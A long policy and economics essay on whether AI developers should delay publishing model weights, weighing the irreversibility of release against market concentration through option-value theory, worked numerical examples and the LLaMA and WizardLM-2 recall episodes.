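# Can a Model Release Be Undone? Irreversibility, Market Concentration and the Case for Waiting to Publish AI Weights

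## The argument and the two claims it rests on

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that make it work. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which fit on a USB stick, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and modify the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people use the model through an app or programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

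Publishing a model's weights and withholding them both carry dangers. Anyone can download a published model, including criminals and hostile states. The provider of a hosted model decides who may use it and on what terms, and when only a few firms or states have such models, the result is concentration, meaning that a handful of actors control a market or a technology. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, lets a court or regulator break up a private firm, forbid certain contracts or make the firm share data with its rivals. According to the asymmetry argument, a developer in doubt should, as a rule of thumb, hold the weights back, because nobody can recall published weights but a court can still break up a monopoly years later.

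### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July a large group of companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the effort. Google and OpenAI, whose main products are hosted models, signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

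The signatories defend open weights mostly as a way to increase competition. They argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, that customers avoid depending on a single provider, and that competition spreads from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications. But they concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still think a ban would be the wrong response, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and a few closed models would be single points of failure. They do not claim in the letter that the concentration they fear would be permanent, and they do not mention antitrust.

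Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He denies that the company has ever sought a ban on open-weight models, calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disagrees with the letter about safety, arguing that developers can hardly monitor open weights or keep guardrails on them, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He suspects that attackers will have the advantage in biology, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it takes years even in the best case. He proposes tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

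Neither text contains the whole asymmetry argument. The signatories accept that release is hard to reverse but still favour it. Amodei insists that release is irreversible, but he wants tests to settle whether open models add risk and objects to deciding that in advance. This is a different policy from holding back when in doubt. Nor does he suggest that regulators could repair concentration afterwards. The fear he ranks first, above misuse, is that authoritarian governments will use AI to gain "permanent military superiority". That would also be a form of concentration, and no competition authority could reverse it.

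### Four steps

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Release is permanent. After publication the developer cannot recall the weights, repair every copy or see what people do with them.
2. Concentration is correctable. If holding weights back helps a few firms to dominate, courts, regulators and legislators can act later, and the developer itself can still publish.
3. The harms are uncertain and comparable in size. Nobody can show beforehand that misuse would do far more damage than concentration, or far less.
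4. So wait. Between two uncertain harms of similar size, run the risk of the one that people could still repair.

A little algebra makes it easier to see where the weight falls. Let H be the expected harm on either side, which the argument takes to be about equal. Let s be the share of the harm from misuse that society could later make good, r the share of the harm from concentration that it could later undo, and W the cost of waiting. Publishing leaves lasting harm of (1 − s)H. Holding back leaves (1 − r)H, plus W. Holding back is the better choice when

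(r − s)H > W.

If, to use invented figures, society could undo 80 percent of the harm from concentration (r) and repair 30 percent of the harm from misuse (s), waiting would be better as long as the loss from delay was less than half of H. If r were only 35 percent, that limit would fall to a twentieth of H. The result depends on the gap between r and s, and s can be above zero even if the file is permanent. For example, a model that finds software flaws may stay on the internet for good while programmers fix the flaws it finds. But if a model helps someone start a pandemic, nobody can undo the deaths.

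The sum leaves out the value of what people learn while they wait. Economists count this as part of option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps a later decision open. The sum also depends heavily on the assumption of similar harms. The asymmetry argument is meant for models between two extremes. Developers don't need it to decide against releasing a model they believe could help kill millions, and it gives them no reason to hold back a model that adds nothing to what people can already do.

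### Release is permanent

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, most of them then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make this claim in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), writing that there is no "undo" function if serious harms appear after release. They mean that the developer can't stop people from using a flawed model or make them install a repaired one. People who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to refuse the repair.

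The host of a model can monitor use, limit how much any customer does, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that none of them applies to a copy that someone has downloaded. The new owner can retrain the copy, strip out its safety training, connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Sites that offer weights for download can remove a model, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this hinders only casual misusers, not determined ones.

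Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but may become safe to publish later, as safety mechanisms improve and society grows more resilient. They say that a developer who finds significant threats that the benefits do not outweigh should by default look for another route, such as access for vetted researchers or a release in stages. The asymmetry argument's case for waiting comes from the word "initially". It assumes that defences will improve with time and that the developer will then actually publish.

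Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make much the same argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security. Because weight releases are irreversible, they want the costs and benefits of each release weighed rigorously, with no prior commitment to openness. Besides the loss of monitoring and guardrails, they warn of capability overhang, meaning that people may improve a model after its release well beyond what its developer saw in testing. A developer therefore takes an irreversible step based on tests that may understate what the model could do. They call it irresponsible to publish the weights of models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. They acknowledge that withholding weights is not a permanent defence, but say it gives governments time to prepare.

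Defenders of open models accept the premise. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". They list the inability to withdraw access as one of five distinctive properties of open models, along with broader access, greater scope for customisation, local use and weak monitoring. They treat these properties as the source of both the benefits and the risks. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, but local use also prevents the developer from seeing when a criminal runs the model.

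Their objection concerns what follows from irreversibility. The quantity that matters, they argue, is marginal risk: the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and models. An open language model that repeats what Wikipedia contains about a pathogen adds little. To measure the addition, an analyst should

- name the threat and the people behind it,
- describe the risk that exists without open models,
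- describe the defences that exist without them,
- show evidence of what open models add,
- ask how easily new defences could answer it, and
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. They add that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it cannot on its own establish that open models make things worse. In their own analysis of two cases, they found that open models add considerable risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can tune the models to a particular victim and plausible defences are hard to find. They judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws.

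That last judgement dates from February 2024. In August 2026, Scott Alexander described AI systems as very good at hacking and perhaps superhuman in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. A low marginal risk can thus rise within two and a half years, and a developer who has published a model cannot reverse that decision. Substitutes, which are other models or routes that give an actor much the same capability, lower marginal risk. The more good open models there are, the less any further release adds.

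Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and cannot handle dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Someone who stresses irreversibility will object to the last omission, because evidence of harm that emerges after publication comes too late to change the decision. On this view, the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would leave the burden of proof with those who allege the risk. Testing before release, which Amodei asks for, would narrow this disagreement for dangers that a test can detect, but not for the rest.

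### Concentration is correctable

Defenders of this claim are much harder to find. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an early analysis of the trade-off that deals mainly with open source code and open science. Bostrom worried that openness would tighten the race to build advanced AI and so remove the option of pausing. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of a powerful system is ready, a developer with a comfortable lead can take that time, but one with rivals close behind would lose its lead. Against this he weighed the chance that openness would keep a small group from "capturing the future", though he was uncertain about the size and value of that effect. The phrase does not suggest a concentration of power that a court could later reverse.

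Axios' *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech* reported in 2017 that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, considered the concentration of wealth, power and capability in the big technology companies dangerous for democracy and wanted the companies broken up. That position assumes a break-up is possible. But by December 2025, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) listed concentration of power among strong actors as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk, along with destruction by weak actors and loss of control over AI itself. If concentration could be catastrophic, it would be odd to rely on later litigation to correct it.

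The writers who stress that release is permanent also take concentration seriously, but they propose other remedies. Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with democratically chosen members, a special share that lets a public trust outvote other owners, and regulation by democratic governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to sabotage any state that tries to monopolise the most powerful AI. Most of these measures would have to be in place before a firm or state became dominant. The competition law scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) also prefer early action. They expect rules set in advance to work better on the AI industry than later antitrust enforcement, which can take many years in technology markets.

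The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction. Named writers on both sides of the debate defend its claim about weights, but readers mostly have to assume its claim about concentration. One way to defend that assumption doesn't involve the courts. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the warning that high training costs and user-generated data will drive the industry towards a single supplier. If they are right, new competitors may reverse much of the concentration.

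Critics of the asymmetry argument have two main replies. The first is that market concentration may become entrenched, because it reinforces itself or is hard to reverse by law, and would then be as permanent as a published file. The second is that waiting also does harm, because everyone who could have used the model for defence, research or business goes without it in the meantime.

Both sides also tend to assume, with little discussion, that publishing weights reduces concentration, but the evidence for this is thin. Open weights probably help competition among firms that build applications, but their effect on competition among model developers is uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats the question as a key evidence gap. Kapoor and colleagues do not expect open models to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. Seger and colleagues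 point out that a company that publishes a model can incorporate outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire from the community around the model. If publishing weights does little to reduce concentration, then withholding them does little to increase it, and the case for waiting is easier to make.

### Who tends to hold what

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk tend to stress that release is permanent, while competition advocates and the developers of open models stress concentration. An essay from the London policy institute Chatham House describes concentration of power as a fundamental AI risk that only decentralised access can mitigate. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks warns that holding capable models back on speculative grounds could produce "digital feudalism".

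Both sides have money at stake. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his aim. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. The signatories of the July letter include chipmakers and cloud companies that earn money when other people run models. Positions also change quickly, and OpenAI signed the letter within days of the Axios headline that grouped it with Anthropic.

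Many people fit neither camp. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, already described the AI safety community as divided, with many people inside and outside it afraid of concentrating the power to build advanced AI. Bengio, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, credits open-weight models with speeding up safety research, including his own group's, and with sharing power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but rejects centralised access as the answer and wants a well-funded research commons. On competition, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns that large companies can use openness to disguise further consolidation.

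According to Alexander, most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral on open weights. He is neutral too. He argues that governments seldom act before a disaster but nearly always do afterwards, and that the first AI-assisted attack will probably be small, so it makes little sense to use political capital on restrictions now. He concedes that a large attack might come without a small one before it, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing quickly. Even if a small attack did come first, a ban afterwards would stop only new releases, and the weights used in the attack would stay in circulation.

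*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early and forceful statement of the fear of lasting centralisation. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote it to oppose proposals to license the development of powerful models. He reasons that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will do no harm, so a regulator who insists on such a guarantee has to confine the public to a narrow service like ChatGPT. People inside the companies keep the full model, which they can study, alter and use to build a better one. They also gather more data from its users, which extends their lead further. Howard argues that a licensing board makes it harder for newcomers to compete and gives the industry a reason to capture the board. He also expects unscrupulous people to steal the weights, which are easy to copy. He warns that the effects of such rules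 "may turn out to be impossible to undo".

Howard borrows an analogy from three technology policy scholars, who compare badly designed AI policy to leaded petrol, a harmful solution that large profits kept on the market for decades. The example shows how long it can take to correct a harmful policy, but it is weak evidence that the harm would be permanent, since legislators did eventually step in. His assurance that "we have time" relied on a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1 percent chance by 2043, and developments in the three years since have made that forecast look less plausible.

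His argument nevertheless resembles the case for waiting. He too is uncertain, fears an irreversible step, and asks society to "preserve optionality", but the step he fears is regulation. His objection is weaker against one developer that delays releasing one model, because that developer can publish next month if its worries fade, whereas a licensing law creates licence holders with a reason to defend it. The objection is stronger when every leading developer delays at once, because the same few companies then have the full models and everyone else has only the service, even without a law.

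## How economists value waiting before an irreversible decision

In the early 1970s economists began to ask what a delay is worth if people will know more at the end of it. The irreversible decision they had in mind was whether to dam a valley. Hells Canyon, a deep gorge on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, was a wild landscape and a good site for a hydroelectric dam. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), by Anthony Fisher and his co-authors, looked for the canyon's most valuable use by adding up the expected benefits of each use over time, subtracting the costs, and giving later years less weight. Economists call the result the expected net present value, and the usual rule is to go ahead with a project if it is positive.

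The rule ignores that a planner who leaves the canyon alone and later regrets it can still build the dam, while one who floods the canyon can't get it back after finding out how much people would have valued it.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that if the benefits of keeping a valley are uncertain and planners will know more about them later, flooding it now removes the chance to act on that knowledge. Planners should subtract the value of that chance from the expected benefits of the dam. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, came to a similar conclusion from the case of a motorway around Paris whose route would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. This is true even of risk-neutral planners,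 who care only about average results, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion.

### The price of closing off a choice

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a small example that fits the dam. Building costs 1, and the project brings benefits worth either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. The expected net present value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so by the usual rule planners should build.

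Suppose they wait for one period instead and learn which case they are in. If the news is good, they build and gain 3. If it is bad, they keep the valley and lose nothing. The average gain is 1.5, but it arrives a period late. If planners value a benefit next period at 90 percent of the same benefit today, waiting is worth 1.35, which is more than the 1 from building at once. Only planners who value next period's benefits at less than two-thirds of today's should build now. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the bad case, in which planners who built at once have paid for a useless dam.

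The value of this learning is called the quasi-option value. Let D be the net worth, in the second period, of building the dam, and P the worth of keeping the valley. Planners who learn the truth first can pick the better of the two every time, while planners who learn nothing have to pick whichever looks better on average. The quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference between what these two groups can expect:

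QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here E means the average over all possibilities. In Traeger's example P is always 0 and D is either 3 or −1, so the quasi-option value is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 before discounting. It is never negative, because people who choose after seeing the facts do at least as well as those who choose beforehand. It is zero when nothing the planners could learn would change their decision.

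Traeger also states the corrected rule, under which planners should build now only if the net present value is greater than the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, the value of being able to build later even without learning anything. The usual rule compares building now with never building. But planners who decline to build this year can still build the dam later, and a fair comparison has to count what they could gain from doing so.

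Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the size of this correction for a partly hypothetical case. Researchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn, immune to several major corn viruses, in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. If farmers had already cleared the land, the plant would have been gone before anyone knew of it. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving such a tract would yield anything of commercial value. On their figures, the expected future benefits were 3.1 billion dollars from developing the land and only 0.76 billion from preserving it. The option value still came to 0.33 billion, so planners should develop the tract only if doing so brought at least that much more in immediate benefits than preservation did. Irreversibility raises the threshold for development by a calculable amount, but a sufficiently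 profitable project would still meet it.

Fisher and Hanemann stress the assumption that planners learn just as much whether or not they develop the land. This is reasonable for wild corn, which botanists can study without ploughing up its habitat, but much less obvious for a technology whose effects depend on what millions of people do with it.

For waiting to have option value, it must also be possible to reduce the uncertainty in the meantime. Under the cost–benefit guidance of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the correction for option value applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information.

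Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a set price. A company that could build a factory now or later holds such an option and uses it up by building. The expected profits therefore must cover both the construction cost and the value of the lost option. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this idea relates to the older one from environmental economics, and Traeger shows that they measure different things. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off people are when they can wait than when they must decide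 now or never. In the dam example, with next period's benefits at 90 percent, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and Dixit and Pindyck's value is 0.35. Used correctly, both lead to the same decision.

### The same calculation for model weights

Suppose the decision is now about publishing a model's weights instead of building a dam. Publishing brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, because more companies can compete. Society loses 100 if the developer publishes a dangerous model, whether now or later. The developer puts the probability of danger at 15 percent. If it waits one period, it will learn whether the model is dangerous and publish it only if it is safe. The figures are invented, and for simplicity a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

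| | Model is safe (85%) | Model is dangerous (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −80 | 5 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting has an expected value 3.5 higher than releasing now, even though releasing now has a positive expected value and the usual rule would be to publish. Delay lowers the payoff by 10 if the model is safe, an expected loss of 8.5, and raises it by 80 if the model is dangerous, an expected gain of 12.

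The quasi-option value here is the full 8.5, because a developer who waited and learned nothing would expect a loss of 15 against a second-period benefit of 10, and so would never publish. Dixit and Pindyck's value is 3.5, the difference between the value of waiting and that of the best now-or-never choice.

Option value changes the decision only when the probability of danger is between about 11 and 20 percent. Below that range, the developer should publish at once, because the benefit lost by waiting outweighs the harm that waiting might avoid. Above it, immediate release has a negative expected value, so the developer would reject it even without considering option value. Good defences narrow the range. If programmers, doctors or the police could repair enough of the damage to bring the loss below about 77, publishing at once would be better even at a 15 percent risk.

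So far, the only loss from delay has been one period's benefit. If delay also leads to entrenchment, releasing now is better once the expected loss from entrenchment exceeds 3.5. A 5 percent chance of a permanent loss of 70 reaches that threshold. Only the lasting part of the loss counts, so if courts could later undo 80 percent of the harm, the expected loss before any remedy would have to exceed 17.5 for releasing now to be better. If they could undo only 35 percent, it would have to exceed about 5.4.

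**A rival's release.** Next suppose that entrenchment is not a problem, but that a rival may publish an equivalent model during the wait, with probability q. If the rival does publish and the model is dangerous, the harm happens anyway, and the developer has given up a period's benefit without preventing it. If the rival's release brings no benefit of its own, waiting is worth 8.5 − 15q, which falls below 5 once q is greater than about 0.23. On these figures, a developer who sees a one-in-four chance of a close substitute within months should publish now.

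That result depends on counting no benefit from the rival's release. If the rival instead publishes at the start of the wait, and its model is just as useful to other companies, society gets 5, the same as from an immediate release. Waiting yields 8.5 if the rival holds back and 5 if it doesn't, so it can't do worse than releasing now, however likely the rival is to publish. If the rival publishes only at the end of the wait, the first period's benefit is lost, and the limit for q is about 0.26. A rival's release therefore weakens the case for waiting only when it brings the harm without the benefit, or brings the benefit late. How much benefit to count depends on who is judging. An American official who cares which country's models the world builds on would count little benefit from a Chinese release, while a startup that can run either model would count a lot.

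If the developer learns nothing during the delay, waiting is worth 0, because the benefit from the second period alone doesn't justify the risk of release. Releasing now is worth 5, so it is the better choice. Real tests give partial knowledge. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models, it has to catch about 74 percent of them for waiting to be better than releasing now. Capability overhang makes that figure harder to reach.

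A 10 percent chance that a rival publishes and a test that misses one dangerous model in ten would not reverse the ranking individually, but together they cut the advantage of waiting from 3.5 to about 0.8. An expected entrenchment loss of 1 would then make immediate release the better choice. To defend a delay, a developer therefore needs a view on how good its tests are, how close its rivals are and how withholding the weights affects the market, as well as the fact that published weights are permanent.

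### When waiting is irreversible too

Climate economists faced the same problem a generation ago. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows exactly how harmful they are. But cutting emissions also involves irreversible spending. An electricity company that installs expensive equipment to cut its emissions can't get its money back if warming proves mild.

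Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed two opposing effects of expecting to learn more. Today, a society may want to emit less, to avoid permanent damage, but it may equally want to invest less in pollution control, to avoid building equipment that turns out to be wasted. Pindyck described the same opposition in work on environmental policy in 2000, weighing the sunk costs of a regulation against the "sunk benefits" of preventing damage.

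Irreversibility alone therefore gives no general reason to hold back. Each choice closes off some options, and the right one depends on which lost options are worth more. Climate economists have disagreed about that even with decades of data. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* reports that the economic effect of sunk costs and political inflexibility is often larger than the effect of permanent environmental damage, which favours a less cautious policy. The paper then revisits that result for cases with a tipping point that society could still avoid. At least one earlier simulation found the opposite, with the build-up of greenhouse gases mattering more than the sunk investment.

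The asymmetry argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that only one side is irreversible. If market concentration can be corrected, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies almost unchanged, because releasing weights is like developing the canyon, and a developer who waits can still publish. If concentration can become entrenched, both choices carry a risk of irreversible harm, as in Kolstad's analysis, and the theory supports no presumption either way. People who stress permanent weights and people who stress permanent monopolies therefore disagree mostly about facts. They could accept the same economics and still disagree about how often, or how quickly, dominant firms lose their position.

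"Irreversible" is also hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A startup that closes while waiting for a model has closed for good, and a patient who would have benefited from a tool this year can't be treated last year. Precautions can be irreversible too, since the money, time and opportunities they use up don't come back. Objecting to every irreversible step would therefore mean objecting to both publishing and waiting.

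Sunstein distinguishes two more useful meanings of irreversibility. One is the option value that Arrow and Fisher describe, which is the value of the flexibility that an irreversible step takes away. The other concerns losses, such as the extinction of a species, that people do not regard as interchangeable with money or other goods. The numerical example leaves out this second meaning, because it puts a possible catastrophe and a more competitive market on a single scale. Someone who thinks that no amount of competition could compensate for a pandemic will reject the example, including its finding that an entrenchment loss above 3.5 justifies release. But that person still has to decide what to do if withholding weights endangers something else that money can't replace, such as democratic control over governments and armies.

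### What economists conclude about adopting AI

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI, mostly to the question of how fast businesses and public services should adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses. If this "disaster" happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that the models harm students.

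A sector in their model should adopt the new technology once

gain today > μ × λ × η × lasting loss.

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were, and η is the chance that the sector would then be unable to switch back. The lasting loss includes the harm and the output that the old technology would have produced. If a sector can always switch back, η is zero, and the sector should adopt the new technology as soon as that technology is more productive, because the risk of being unable to switch back is the only reason to delay in this model.

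In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 20 percent, λ at 5 percent a year and η at one half. To justify adoption, today's yearly gain then has to be more than half a percent of the lasting loss. Each year without a disaster slowly lowers the estimate of danger. Under their formula, it falls from 20 percent to about 18 after two years and to about 8 after twenty. It is best to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

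Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. The result holds only if the damage in a sector would be larger than the technology's output there. For smaller damages, faster growth means faster adoption. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because they follow largely from the assumption that a disaster would take twenty years on average to appear.

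Two features of the model matter more for weights. In the main version, the only loss from a delay is the output that people would have enjoyed in the meantime. No firm becomes dominant while society waits, and Acemoglu and Lensman leave the influence of market structure on misuse for later work. The model includes irreversible adoption but not irreversible concentration, so it isn't surprising that its planner is cautious. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, much as Fisher and Hanemann assumed about the wild corn.

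Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that last assumption. He distinguishes lab learning, in which researchers discover harms without real-world use, from learning by doing, in which harms appear only through such use. In his two-period model of learning by doing, wider adoption makes people more likely to discover that the technology is harmful.

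Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 50 a period. Planners who can't learn anything should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. Planners who can learn from use and then stop should accept a chance of up to one in three. At that level, they expect to lose about 6.7 in the first period and gain the same amount in the second, because they will continue only if no harm has appeared. For these planners, being able to learn is a reason to adopt sooner. Gans's results, compared with a world in which nobody can learn, are as follows.

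| How society learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; mild pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on today's evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't. If adoption is irreversible and only real use reveals the harm, optimists should start on a smaller scale than they otherwise would, in case the technology proves harmful. Mild pessimists may do best to try it on a limited scale to learn whether their fears are justified.

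Which kind of learning applies depends on the danger. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers among the harms that Gans considers hard to assess without real use. Specialists can learn much more in advance about whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen or breaks into a test network. A developer can usefully wait for those results, but waiting won't show it how publication would affect competition or what inventive criminals would do with the file.

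Publishing weights is also hard to do in the small first steps that Gans recommends in the irreversible case. A hospital can adopt a tool in one ward, but a developer who publishes weights on the internet can't limit who gets them. A hosted model comes closer to a small first step, because the provider can learn from real use and still withdraw access. In a 2024 column for Business and Finance, Gans accepted that some harms from AI would be hard to reverse, and favoured small experiments over a general pause.

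Gans also warns that by the time harm appears, the dominant approach to AI may be so far ahead that regulators have no good alternative to promote. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped the industry and displaced designs that might have been safer or more efficient. He proposes public funding for a variety of approaches, including ones the market neglects. This would make a concentrated industry easier to correct later without requiring anyone to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

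In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too fast because they keep all the output and bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Their conclusions apply only partly to publishing weights. A company that publishes a model escapes much of the harm but also gives away much of the benefit to its users and competitors, so it might publish too early or too late from society's point of view. Buhai's *Real Option AI* (2025) treats the timing of AI companies' releases as a series of options, with cheap updates that a firm can easily reverse and rarer, more expensive changes of direction that it can't. It covers reputation and debt but not harm to the public.

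Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all model the adoption of AI in general, where many users each decide whether to switch. A weight release is a single decision by one developer that permanently gives everyone else more options, including people who mean harm. The first welfare model to compare release directly with central control appeared only in 2026. The adoption models omit the chance that a rival publishes first and the lasting harm of leaving the technology in a few hands, so anyone who applies them to weights has to add both.

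## Taking a model back: published weights compared with hosted models

Waiting to publish a model's weights has option value only if the developer cannot take them back afterward. Several companies have tried to withdraw weights that had reached the internet, but in every well-documented case copies stayed in circulation.

### Attempts to recall published weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights only with researchers whose applications it approved, case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone shared the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users' computers pass directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Three days later Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Hugging Face complied.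 Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by its way of sharing models.

On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a script that downloaded the weights. Other users had made copies of the script, and GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories. Nobody knows how many people had the weights themselves by then.

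Others were already building on the model. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on a personal computer. Stanford researchers tuned one of the smallest versions at modest cost to make Alpaca, which they found comparable to one of OpenAI's commercial models. In June two US senators wrote to Meta that anyone in the world could now use the full model "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A month later Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses.

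LLaMA's weights leaked despite a restricted release. Seger and colleagues propose that developers give vetted researchers access to models the developers consider too risky to publish. Giving those researchers the weights would carry the same risk, since any one of them could leak the weights to everyone, whereas researchers using a hosted model could leak only its outputs.

WizardLM-2 is a clearer test, because its developers published it on purpose and changed their minds within hours. A team at Microsoft Research Asia made it by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The team published the weights on 15 April 2024, or on the 16th by some accounts, and then deleted them from GitHub and Hugging Face. In a message reproduced by Android Authority, it apologised on 16 April for having "accidentally missed" a compulsory test for toxic output. Microsoft's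 Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the files and uploaded them again to the same two sites by the time the team deleted them.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, kept offering WizardLM-2 after the withdrawal and saw a surge of interest from people who presumed the model was toxic. OctoAI then had a partner, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test the team had missed. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33 percent of 9,900 prompts, compared with 89.46 percent for Mixtral 8x22B. It did worse than Mixtral only on a set of 50 adversarial prompts, passing 96 percent to Mixtral's 100. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but if the figures are right, the failed recall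 did little harm because anyone could already download a more toxic model.

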